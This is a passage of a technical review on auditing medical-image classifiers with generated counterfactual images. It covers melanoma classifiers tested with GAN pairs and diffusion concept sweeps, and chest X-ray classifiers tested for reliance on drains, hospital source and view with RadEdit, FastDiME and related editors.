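Dermatologists diagnose melanoma from a lesion's colours and structures, so if an edit adds irregular dark blotches to a mole and the melanoma score rises, the classifier may be right. A ruler in the image, by contrast, has no bearing on whether the lesion is cancerous, so a classifier that changes its score when one appears has made a mistake.

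A single edit to a lesion can change the correct answer under the 7-point checklist. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto et al., 2019) describes the scoring. An atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels earn two points each. Irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and regression structures earn one each, and a total of three makes the lesion suspicious. A mole with only irregular streaks scores one point. If an edit adds a blue-whitish veil, the mole scores three, and a doctor ought to treat it differently.

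These features reflect changes in the tissue. *Melanoma Biomarkers and Their Potential Application for In Vivo Diagnostic Imaging Modalities* links atypical dots and globules to clumps of melanocytes, the pigment cells that turn cancerous in melanoma, and atypical vessels to the growth of new blood vessels. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* defines an atypical network as one whose lines vary more than usual in colour, thickness and spacing. A regular network is normal in a mole, so adding "pigment network" to an image could make the lesion look more or less dangerous, depending on whether the network is atypical or regular.

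An ideal classifier's logit should therefore change by a definite amount. Suppose a veil appears in 20% of melanomas and 2% of benign lesions, independently of everything else in the image. Adding a veil then raises the logit by 2.5, because the feature's contribution goes from log(0.80/0.98) = −0.20 to log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30. A classifier that ignored the veil would be worse than one that responded to it. In real lesions the features occur together, so nobody knows how much the logit should change for a particular image. Researchers can still find out which features a classifier responds to, and dermatologists can judge whether it should respond to them.

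### Image pairs on either side of the threshold

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this for five dermatology classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe. The researchers built SIIM-ISIC as a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

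Their image generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, not a diffusion model. In a GAN, one network makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. DeGrave and colleagues gave the generator a photograph and a target score. Its training rewarded three things:

- The new image had to look real.
- The classifier's score for it had to land near the target.
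- Running the new image back through the generator had to restore something close to the original.

The third reward keeps the changes small. The researchers lowered its weight from 100 to 3, judging by eye when the differences became visible.

This generator is trained against the classifier under test, as in an attack. Because it is trained to change the classifier's score, the evidence of fragility comes from what it altered to do so, not from the changed score itself.

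The researchers made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant, and compared them with each other. If the generator slightly blurs or tints everything it produces, both versions have the same blur or tint. The comparison therefore controls for such changes, much as an identity reconstruction would.

A generator can also change features that the classifier ignores if those features occur with melanoma in the generator's training data. DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by adding a red dot to every melanoma image used to train the generator. The classifier had trained on images without dots, so it was unlikely to depend on them. With the original version of the method, the generator altered the dot anyway, which would have led an investigator to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on it. This happened because the second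 network compared each generated image only with real images that had similar scores. After the researchers had it compare each generated image with any real image, the generator no longer altered the dot.

### What the dermatologists found

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They recorded which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. At first they described the differences in their own words, and later they mostly chose from a list built from those descriptions. The researchers had already discarded images with visible flaws and pairs whose scores were not on opposite sides of the threshold. They kept the same 100 dermoscopic and 92 ordinary clinical photographs for all five classifiers.

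| Feature | Effect on melanoma scores | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Raised them, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Raised them in DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually raised them | Sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil | Raised them in some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC | Sign of melanoma |
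| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied | Possible clue to age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually lowered them on dermoscopic images | Possible clue to the part of the body |
| Skin grooves | Lowered them in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Possible clue to body part, age or sun exposure |
| Pinker image | Direction varied | Lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Raised them on clinical images | Lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

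Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. ModelDerm's response to dark pigment was reversed on dermoscopic images, possibly because its developers had trained it only on clinical photographs. A classifier can also give a wrong answer when it relies on a sound feature. For example, Scanoma called one benign lesion malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy too.

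Colour balance is the clearest fault, and the researchers could test it without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 ISIC images and ran the results through all five classifiers. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower melanoma scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as in the generated pairs. How often a feature differs within pairs is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the score. The dermatologists noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm's score changed most under the colour shift, falling by 0.17.

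The finding about darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret. It was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. But the generator can't separate a darker patient from a darker photograph, so the pairs don't show which of the two the classifier responds to. Either would be a problem, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin.

Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in each pair looked more malignant, even though other classifiers were more accurate at diagnosis.

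### Moving one concept at a time

The GAN pairs show the direction of an effect but give no comparable measure of its size, because each generator changes the image as much as is needed to cross the threshold. Rahman and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model to draw lesions from seven numbers, which they call knobs, one for each checklist feature. They trained it without using the classifiers they planned to test.

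Training the model required values for all seven features in thousands of ISIC 2020 images, but experts had not labelled the images for those features. The researchers estimated the missing values with a network trained on the expert labels in Derm7pt. A second network, trained separately on the same Derm7pt images, measured whether adjusting the model's setting for a feature changed that feature in the image.

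To test a classifier, they took the seven values of a real lesion, fixed the random starting noise and moved one knob from 0 to 1 while leaving the other six alone. They then computed

effect = f(x at 1) − f(x at 0)

where f is the melanoma logit, and averaged it over 64 such sequences based on benign lesions and 64 based on melanomas. This resembles the paired measure in Winkler's ink experiment, except that both images are artificial and neither shows a patient. They also ran the sweeps from two constructed sets of values. One combined high values for a melanoma on every feature (mostly the 90th percentile), and the other combined low values for a benign lesion (the 10th percentile). Those images were less realistic and served only for checking the method.

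### Why the colours were wrong

Before they could measure anything, the researchers had to repair the colour drift mentioned earlier, which put about four in five of their test images outside the normal colour range. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, had explained how such a fault arises. Most diffusion models never quite turn their training images into pure noise. Averaging over all the pixels in the last training step gives

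mean(x_T) = √ᾱ_T mean(x_0) + √(1−ᾱ_T) mean(ε)

With the noise schedule that Rahman and colleagues used, √ᾱ_T is about 0.006, which is negligible compared with the noise in a single pixel, whose standard deviation is 1. But averaging over the 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1/128, or about 0.008. The remaining trace of the image's colour is then about as large as the noise, so the network learns to use the average to help estimate the real colour.

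Generation starts from pure noise, whose average varies by chance. The network still uses that average to infer how light or colourful the image should be, so a chance value of 0.008 can register as a sign of a very light or strongly coloured picture. The averages of the starting noise explained 90% of the variance in the colour of the finished images.

For the repair, the researchers fitted a linear formula to the same relationship, colour = Wm + b, where m holds the noise averages for red, green and blue. For each image, they sampled a target colour from the range found in real lesions, solved for the m that would produce it, and shifted the noise to have those averages without changing its pattern. After the repair, 6.6% to 13.3% of the images were still outliers, compared with 2.4% of real melanomas and 0.6% of real benign lesions.

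Without this repair, the colour errors could easily have obscured the results. Changing only the target colour, with the same noise and the same seven values, shifted the melanoma classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, and darker images scored higher.

### Classifiers with a known answer

To test the method, Rahman and colleagues trained extra classifiers as positive controls, each detecting a single checklist feature, and checked whether the method could identify that feature. The method passed if the knob for that feature produced the largest significant increase from at least three of the four starting points, a criterion they wrote into their code beforehand. A negative control, trained on randomly shuffled melanoma diagnoses, had to respond much less than the real melanoma classifiers.

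The method failed. The pigmentation control passed from all four starting points, but the blue-whitish veil control failed from all four. The veil control raised the veil logit by only 1.2, while the vascular and pigmentation controls each raised it by 4.9.

The control was faulty. The researchers had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated veil values from the quarter with the lowest. But only 41 of the 33,126 images had a value of 0.5 or higher, so almost none of the "high" images had a veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in vascular structures. A network trained on these groups would learn to detect vessels, so the large response to the vascular knob was probably correct.

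The researchers then matched each image with a high value of the chosen feature to a control with a low value, the same melanoma diagnosis and similar values for the other six features. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen feature and by at most 0.158 in any other. They did this for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, with four classifiers for each, and all 16 combinations of feature and classifier passed.

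That result is less independent than it looks. The researchers designed the matched controls after seeing the first failure, and the four classifiers for each feature share the same training pairs, so this is closer to four successes than to 16. The test is also partly circular, because the network that labelled the controls' training images also supplied the values for the diffusion model. If it mislabelled hair as pigment network, the diffusion model's setting for that feature and the matching control could both have learned hair and still agreed perfectly.

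To reduce that risk, the researchers built another set of controls using labels from the second network. All 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation passed. There were only 37 pairs for regression structures, fewer than the minimum of 50, so the researchers could not test them. But both labelling networks were trained on Derm7pt and may share some of its errors.

The matched controls also allowed a comparison with an older method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which finds a direction in a classifier's activations that separates images with a feature from images without it. TCAV found the right feature in 11 of the 16 controls. Rahman and colleagues attributed part of this weakness to the layers they examined. In the last layers of two of the three network designs, TCAV's score in any single run could only be 0 or 1. DeGrave (2024) had decided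 against using TCAV in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* because of doubts about its assumptions.

### Responses from classifiers that learned nothing about melanoma

The negative control, a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses, had met the original pass mark. Its largest effect was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But its logits also varied far less than theirs. Relative to the spread of each classifier's logits, the control's response was 0.47 times the melanoma classifiers' median, above the limit of 0.25. The researchers therefore trained 17 more such controls, for a total of 18.

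These give a baseline, or null distribution, for how much a network responds to the knobs when it has had no chance to learn about melanoma. The responses were far from zero, and the method found a significant increase in 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point. Eleven of the 18 classifiers responded most to the pigmentation knob, and four would have passed as pigmentation controls.

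A network's output depends on the image even if the network learned nothing useful in training, and making a lesion much darker changes the image a lot. The statistical test detects that the output changes, but not whether the change is related to melanoma.

### The effect of pigmentation

Rahman and colleagues first tested six melanoma classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. The table shows the four knobs that each raised the measured value of their intended feature more than any other knob did.

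| Knob | Points on the checklist | Mean change in melanoma logit | Compared with shuffled-label classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 1 | +2.77 | Above the 95th percentile |
| Regression structures | 1 | +2.17 | Above the 95th percentile |
| Vascular structures | 2 | +0.29 | Above it on average, but in only two of six classifiers |
| Pigment network | 2 | +0.05 | Not above it |

They then trained nine more classifiers with different random seeds. Pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15, by 3.12 on average, and had the largest effect of the four adjusted features in 12 of them. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000 instead, by 4.01 on average. The effect of regression structures did not carry over to the HAM10000 classifiers, where it averaged only 0.53 and was clearly positive in just one.

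An increase of 3.12 in the classifier's melanoma score multiplies the implied odds of melanoma by about 23, which would raise a probability of 0.05 to 0.54. But changing pigmentation from 0 to 1 is a far larger change than the usual difference between two lesions. In the classifiers' training images, three quarters of the estimated pigmentation values were below 0.232.

The pigmentation effect in the original six melanoma classifiers was 1.01 relative to the spread of each classifier's logits, compared with a mean of 0.23 in the null classifiers. The 95th percentile of the null classifiers was 0.88, not far below 1.01, and one of the six melanoma classifiers fell below it. That percentile is a rough estimate because there were only 18 null classifiers. The effect's consistency across 21 melanoma classifiers and two training datasets is better evidence than its margin over the null.

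The sizes of the effects don't match the features' medical importance. The two features worth two points each had almost no effect, while pigmentation, worth one point, had the largest. The classifiers may weigh the signs of melanoma badly, or the generated changes may not show those signs accurately.

### When one knob changes several features

The pigmentation knob increased measured pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also increased measured streaks by 3.2 and measured blue-whitish veil by 7.2. Such unwanted changes are called cross-talk. The veil figure may be so high partly because veils are rare in these images, so the standard deviation of their score is probably tiny and any change looks large.

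The cause is much the same as with the red dot. A generator trained on labels learns whatever occurs with each label, and dark irregular pigment, streaks and veils often occur together. The test for whether a knob works doesn't rule out these side effects, because it only requires the pigmentation knob to raise measured pigmentation more than the other six knobs do. The knob could pass and still change another feature more than it changes pigmentation.

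Some artifacts are hard to add cleanly, even though they lie on top of the lesion or beside it and so should be easier to isolate than changes to the lesion itself. TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel (2025), in *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ISIC images and added artifacts to generated lesions. They counted an edit as successful if it changed an artifact detector's score more than edits for other artifacts did and left the diagnosis and other artifacts unchanged. On melanomas, the success rate was 99% for gel bubbles, 91% for hair, 74% for rulers and 59% for ink.

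Cross-talk in the pigmentation control makes it unclear which features the classifier used, but it matters less for judging whether the classifier responded correctly. If the control really adds irregular blotches, streaks and a veil, it adds four points on the checklist, and a dermatologist would want the melanoma score to rise.

Rahman and colleagues tried to separate them afterwards with a regression:

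Δlogit ≈ Σ b_j Δc_j + b_L ΔL\* + b_a Δa\* + b_b Δb\*

Here Δc_j is the measured change in checklist feature j, and L\*, a\* and b\* describe the image's average lightness and colour. The change in veil is probably not the main cause of the pigmentation effect. In the six original classifiers, it accounted for only 0.09 to 0.50 logits of the effect, while pigmentation itself accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 and average colour for 0.38 to 1.40. In the 31 sequences where measured pigmentation rose more than any other feature, the knob still raised the logit by about 2.

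The colour share is more troubling because the regression can't separate the effect of a darker lesion, which is a sign of melanoma, from that of a darker photograph, which isn't. Both lower the average lightness of the image. The regression also explained only 10% to 29% of the variance in the logit changes, so the checklist measurements and average colour together missed most of what changed the scores.

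Cross-talk can also hide an effect. The vascular knob barely changed the melanoma scores, although vascular structures were the feature most strongly associated with those scores on real images. According to the regression, the added vessels raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, but the knob also weakened other features, including the pigment network, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. The small total change therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers ignore blood vessels.

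Using the generator to increase regression structures raised melanoma scores in the ISIC 2020 classifiers, but in real images these structures were associated with lower scores after adjusting for the other features. The researchers could not explain the disagreement, and their statistical regression identified the right feature in only two of the four matched controls for regression structures.

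### Small images and no dermatologists

The generated images are 128 pixels wide, and the researchers shrank the real training images to match. The fine lines of a pigment network can easily disappear at that size, which might help explain why the network knob had no effect on melanoma scores. Some of the pattern must have survived, though, because the matched controls learned to detect it. A classifier in a clinic would normally work from higher-resolution images and might respond differently.

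On PH2 images from another hospital, the measuring network detected veils, streaks and regression structures well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92. But it was barely better than chance at telling an atypical pigment network from a typical one (AUROC 0.58), a distinction that earns two points on the checklist. PH2 has no labels for pigmentation or vascular structures, so the network's detection of the feature behind the main result was not tested on outside data.

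The melanoma classifiers also performed worse on the generated images. Their AUROC was between 0.870 and 0.913 on real images, but only 0.629 to 0.677 at separating images generated from melanoma values from those generated from benign values. The generated melanomas must lack some of the features the classifiers use to recognise real ones, and changing these values can't test features that the diffusion model doesn't generate.

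The main limitation is that no dermatologist looked at the images. A doctor could compare the two ends of each sweep, as the dermatologists did with the GAN pairs, and judge whether the knob added irregular pigment, added a veil or just darkened the picture. Without that judgment, the 3.12 logits show that these classifiers respond strongly to whatever the pigmentation knob changes, but not whether they should.

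## Edited chest X-rays that test for reliance on hospital and treatment clues

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. On an X-ray it appears as a dark area at the edge of the lung, and a small one is hard to spot. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up as two thin parallel white lines. A network trained to detect pneumothorax can learn to detect the drain instead. It would then tend to miss patients who don't have a drain yet and keep flagging patients whose lungs have recovered but whose drain is still in place.

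Testing whether a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax requires X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. These make up only 1% of the public dataset CANDID-PTX, and its test set has 16 of them. A diffusion model could create more by removing the pneumothorax from X-rays that show both, if its own shortcuts don't make it remove the drain too. Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE, which edits images using a text prompt and no masks. In one example, the drain disappeared along with the pneumothorax. In another, removing the signs of COVID-19 also removed the letter that marks the side of the body and changed the field of view.

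If an edit meant to remove a pneumothorax also removes the chest drain, it can hide a classifier's reliance on drains. A classifier that detects only drains will label the edited image "no pneumothorax" and appear to be right.

Such side effects are common in editors without masks. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited X-rays with text prompts alone and had a radiologist and a radiology resident examine 800 of the results. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs, which is medically plausible, but also in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding requested.

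Cooke and colleagues then ran edited versions of normal X-rays through four existing classifiers. Adding one finding changed the scores for all the others, which the researchers interpret as shortcut learning. Some of those changes may have been correct, because an edit that also enlarges the heart should raise the score for an enlarged heart.

*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) studied edits that add a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The findings most strongly associated with effusions in real X-rays tended to change the most. Some reported drift scores exceed 1, the maximum under the paper's own formula, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

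### How RadEdit removes the disease and keeps the drain

RadEdit's diffusion model learned from 487,680 chest X-rays in three public datasets. To remove a pneumothorax, the user supplies the X-ray, an edit mask over the pneumothorax, a keep mask over the drain and the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common radiological description of a normal chest X-ray. The program encodes the X-ray into the compressed latent space and then works as follows:

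1. For every step t, it mixes the encoded X-ray with fresh, independent noise to get a noisy version x̂_t. It then calculates the noise vector that leads from each version to the next, less noisy one: z_t = (x̂_{t−1} − μ̂_t) / σ_t, where μ̂_t is the model's own estimate of that next version. Denoising with these vectors and the original prompt reproduces the encoded X-ray.
2. Starting from the noisiest version, it predicts the noise twice, once with the new prompt and once with a blank one. Inside the edit mask it uses ε_blank + 15(ε_prompt − ε_blank), which pushes strongly towards a healthy lung. Everywhere else it uses ε_blank.
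3. It takes one denoising step and adds the stored noise, σ_t z_t.
4. It restores the original inside the keep mask: x_{t−1} ← m_keep ⊙ x̂_{t−1} + (1 − m_keep) ⊙ x_{t−1}.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until no noise is left, and the decoder turns the result into an X-ray.

Unlike RadEdit, the earlier method DiffEdit cannot adjust the image outside its single mask. When Pérez-García and colleagues used DiffEdit to add an opaque patch to a lung, it left a dark gap between the patch and the heart. DiffEdit can also generate its own mask from the prompt, but the masks it generated for pneumothorax often missed part of the disease and included the drain.

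The type of inversion used in step 1 also matters. The researchers edited X-rays of healthy lungs to add fluid, then checked whether a segmentation model still outlined the lungs in the same place. On a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the original outlines, the model scored 95.5 on unedited X-rays and 93.9 on those edited with RadEdit. Its score was 86.2 when RadEdit used DDIM inversion instead, and 80.1 when the edits were made with LANCE, even with RadEdit's type of inversion.

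The masks work best when the disease and the clue don't overlap, but a drain for a pneumothorax sits in the same space as the trapped air. Because restoration comes last, the keep mask takes precedence wherever the two masks overlap, so a strip of the original pneumothorax may remain around the drain. The keep mask also restores latent values, not pixels, so the decoder can still alter fine detail inside it.

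Finally, a filter discards poor edits. A separate model, BioViL-T, converts images and text into vectors that are close together when an image fits a description. The filter compares the change in the image vector, ΔI, with the change in the text vector, ΔT:

S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

A score near 1 means the image changed in the direction the words describe. The researchers discarded edits that scored below 0.2. According to Pérez-García and colleagues, the filter isn't suited to detecting the kinds of artifacts that LANCE and DiffEdit produce, so a high score doesn't show that the rest of the X-ray stayed the same.

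### Removing COVID-19 and pneumothorax

The COVID-19 experiment tests for acquisition shift, a difference in how or where images were made. It follows work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found that COVID-19 classifiers relied on such differences. All the positive X-rays came from the BIMCV collection and all the negative ones from MIMIC-CXR. A network can separate the two collections by their side markers or field of view without learning anything about COVID-19.

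The researchers used RadEdit to remove signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV X-rays. The edit masks were boxes around these signs, and the keep mask covered everything else, so in this experiment nothing outside the boxes could change. After filtering, they had 2,774 images that were meant to show no signs of disease but still had all the usual features of a BIMCV X-ray.

The pneumothorax experiment tests for manifestation shift, a difference in how a disease appears or in what appears alongside it. The researchers removed the pneumothorax from CANDID-PTX images but kept the drain, which gave them about 630 images.

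For each experiment, they trained a biased classifier and a more robust one. They trained the more robust COVID-19 classifier on positive and negative X-rays that all came from BIMCV, so an X-ray's source couldn't reveal the diagnosis. They trained the more robust pneumothorax classifier on a different dataset, SIIM-ACR, to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

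| Edit | Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removed, hospital features kept | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 removed, hospital features kept | More robust | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | More robust | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited images should show the disease, so accuracy on them is specificity. The biased COVID-19 classifier called 94.5% of them positive and the biased pneumothorax classifier called 82.1% positive, which are worrying false positive rates even without a comparison to real images. Accuracy on real images reflects both sensitivity and specificity, so the size of each drop in accuracy from real to edited images is only a rough guide.

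Rueckel and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence about drains in real X-rays. Pneumothorax classifiers did significantly worse on images that showed a drain but no pneumothorax.

RadEdit also exposed failures in segmentation models by adding pacemakers to healthy X-rays. The edits lowered the overlap score from 97.4 to 85.0 for a model trained mostly on healthy lungs, and from 95.5 to 87.3 for one trained on more varied patients.

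### Using a second classifier to check the edits

A biased classifier could fail on edited images for reasons unrelated to its bias, such as RadEdit not removing all of the disease or leaving behind a smudge that looks like disease. In that case the more robust classifier should fail too. It didn't fail to nearly the same degree, which is good evidence that most of the edits worked.

The more robust COVID-19 classifier still labeled 24% of the edited images positive, which could be because it made mistakes or because some disease remained. Even if all of those images still showed COVID-19, the biased classifier would misclassify roughly 70% of the full set. The same calculation for pneumothorax gives about 64%. Leftover disease is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although a classifier that is correct on only three quarters of real images could also miss some of it. A blinded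 reading by radiologists would settle this more directly.

The check is less likely to catch traces of editing that affect only the biased classifier. Two networks trained on different images learn different features, so one may ignore a faint seam that the other treats as a sign of disease. The pneumothorax comparison is especially poorly controlled because the two classifiers differ in training data, network design and task, so the more robust one may have done better for reasons unrelated to drains.

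Its drop from 93.7% to 81.7% is also ambiguous. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute it to a mild version of the same problem, but a strip of pneumothorax around the drain would have a similar effect. SIIM-ACR does contain X-rays with drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used it to build a deliberately biased training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

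In the COVID-19 test, the biased classifier may have misclassified some edited images because it had memorized the original X-rays. The researchers had set aside only 384 of the positive BIMCV X-rays for testing, so unless they made several versions of each, most of the 2,774 edited images must come from X-rays that the classifier was trained on, labeled as positive. Memorization can't be the main cause of the failure, however, because the more robust classifier was also trained on positive X-rays from the same collection and still correctly classified 76.0% of the edited images as negative.

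The COVID-19 result also doesn't show which clue the biased classifier used. The classifier was relying on something outside the boxes or on traces of the edit inside them. Possible clues include side markers, contrast and field of view.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that using a generated image makes it hard to separate the classifier's behavior from the generator's. Their method instead changes pixels directly, using values from images that the classifier classifies as diseased. They tested it on brain scans and skin lesions. The method can show what changes a classifier's prediction, but the altered images don't have to look like real disease, so it wouldn't produce a believable X-ray of a recovered patient with a drain.

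### Changing the drain instead of the disease

Weng and colleagues add or remove the suspected shortcut without changing the disease. Their method, FastDiME, uses a shortcut detector to guide the edits. Its predecessor, DiME, had to run a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean image for the detector. FastDiME uses the one-step estimate x̂_0 instead, so the number of operations grows linearly with the number of steps rather than quadratically. It is up to 20 times faster than earlier methods.

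The program also makes its own mask, so nobody has to outline the drain by hand. Once the estimate is clear enough, the program compares it with the original X-ray, allows changes only where the two differ enough, and restores the original everywhere else. To make the edit less likely to alter the disease, the researchers trained the shortcut detector only on images of patients with the disease.

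They tested this on classifiers with a known amount of bias. In the most biased training set, every diseased image and no healthy image had the shortcut. In the next, 75% of diseased and 25% of healthy images had it, and in the last it was equally common in both. The table shows changes in the classifier's predicted probability of disease.

| Shortcut and diagnosis | Diseased training images with shortcut | AUROC, equally biased test set | AUROC, balanced test set | Average size of change | Change after removal | Change after adding |
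|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

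More biased classifiers responded more strongly to the edits, as they should if the method works. Pacemakers were not a useful clue for the balanced classifiers, yet their scores still moved by 0.12 on average, a third of the 0.36 for the most biased classifier, probably because the edits also changed other things. The signed changes separate the effect of the shortcut from these side effects better, because they are close to zero for the balanced classifiers.

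Adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This classifier clearly relied on drains, since its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains no longer predicted the diagnosis. The most likely explanation for the small drop after removal is that FastDiME often leaves part of the drain behind, although X-rays of patients with drains may also contain other clues to treatment. Someone who tested only removal would have concluded that the classifier barely relied on drains.

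A small mask doesn't help with clues that affect the whole image. Patients too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken lying down, from front to back, so the view can be a clue to disease. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, simulated ten levels of correlation between the view and pleural effusion and trained a classifier at each. They then changed the view of test images with RadCF, a generator based on flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

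The share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% when there was no correlation to 47% when the correlation was strongest. On real images, the AUROC of all ten classifiers stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Editing errors probably account for at least part of the 11%. In a separate comparison by Xing and colleagues, an effusion detector's output matched the original diagnosis on 82.7% of images after RadCF changed the patient's apparent age, but on only 72.6% after it changed the view. RadCF may therefore add or remove some effusions when it changes the view. Those errors can't easily explain the rise to 47%, because they should affect all ten classifiers about equally.

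Scanner type is another clue that can be spread across the whole image. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a test that uses a variational autoencoder, rather than a diffusion model, to change which scanner a chest X-ray appears to come from.

### How often localized editors change the wrong thing

Several image-editing methods from 2026 are designed to confine changes to the intended region without a hand-drawn mask for each patient. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, run two denoising processes side by side, one with the editing instruction and one without it. At every step, a small network called a gate sets how much of the edited version to use at each position. At the end, the program restores the original pixels everywhere outside a mask derived from the gate.

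In a test of 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding, using X-rays from 1,200 patients, the new editor made unrequested changes in 0.8% of its edits. The rate was 7.0% for RadEdit and higher for two newer editors, InstructX2X (8.0%) and PRISM (9.0%). Two readers also examined 240 edits from the new editor and 240 from RadEdit without knowing which editor had produced each image. After they resolved their disagreements, the rates were 1.7% for the new editor and 7.1% for RadEdit. The new editor also preserved medical devices in 476 of 480 X-rays that contained them.

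Copying back the original pixels prevents many of the unrequested changes. Their rate was 4.1% without copying, and 1.4% with copying but no gate. Copying guarantees that nothing changes outside the mask, but the mask can still be in the wrong place.

Afaq and Raza ran the competing editors themselves, and RadEdit depends heavily on the masks it receives, so the gap could be smaller if someone else ran the comparison. All the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR. A rate of about 7% is far too low to account for the false alarm rates of 82% and 94.5% in the RadEdit experiments, but the same rate would be a serious problem in a test where only a few percent of predictions change.

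Counting altered findings also misses subtler changes. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) measured whether edits preserved the age and race that other networks infer from an X-ray. These attributes matter because a diagnostic classifier may respond to them too.

The image editor InstructX2X predicts the noise with and without the instruction and selects the regions where the two predictions differ most. It then limits the edit to areas where radiologists have marked the relevant finding in other patients. The correlation between inferred and actual age was 0.89 on real X-rays, 0.83 after InstructX2X and 0.48 after RadEdit with the same approximate masks. The AUROC for inferring race was 0.996, 0.977 and 0.803, respectively.

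Limiting the region contributed little to this. Without that limit, the age correlation was 0.82 and the AUROC for race was 0.962. Most of the advantage probably comes from training on aligned pairs of X-rays of the same patient on different dates. A model can learn from such pairs what a change in disease looks like when the patient stays the same.

An editor that changes little may also fail to make the requested edit. Xing and colleagues compared ways of adding or removing an effusion in 1,000 X-rays, using a detector to check whether each edit had worked. SDXL, a general image model guided by text alone, succeeded most often, in 77.6% of cases, but a second detector's prediction of the patient's sex matched the record in only 68.0% of the edited images. With RadEdit and a mask, the sex matched in 97.2% of images, but the effusion edit succeeded in only 56.6%. A version of RadEdit that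 takes the diagnosis as a direct input and needs no mask raised edit success to 68.2% and the sex match to 97.6%. However, it altered the X-ray more than the masked version did when the researchers requested no edit.

Devices are still difficult to add or remove without a mask. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to do this in another dataset, a detector found the requested result in 72.9% of the images. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) shows examples in which a large X-ray generator made no meaningful change, or made the same change for different requests. An edit that changes nothing is a particular problem for the drain test, because the pneumothorax is still there and the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm.

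## Attacks that steer a diffusion model towards a wrong diagnosis

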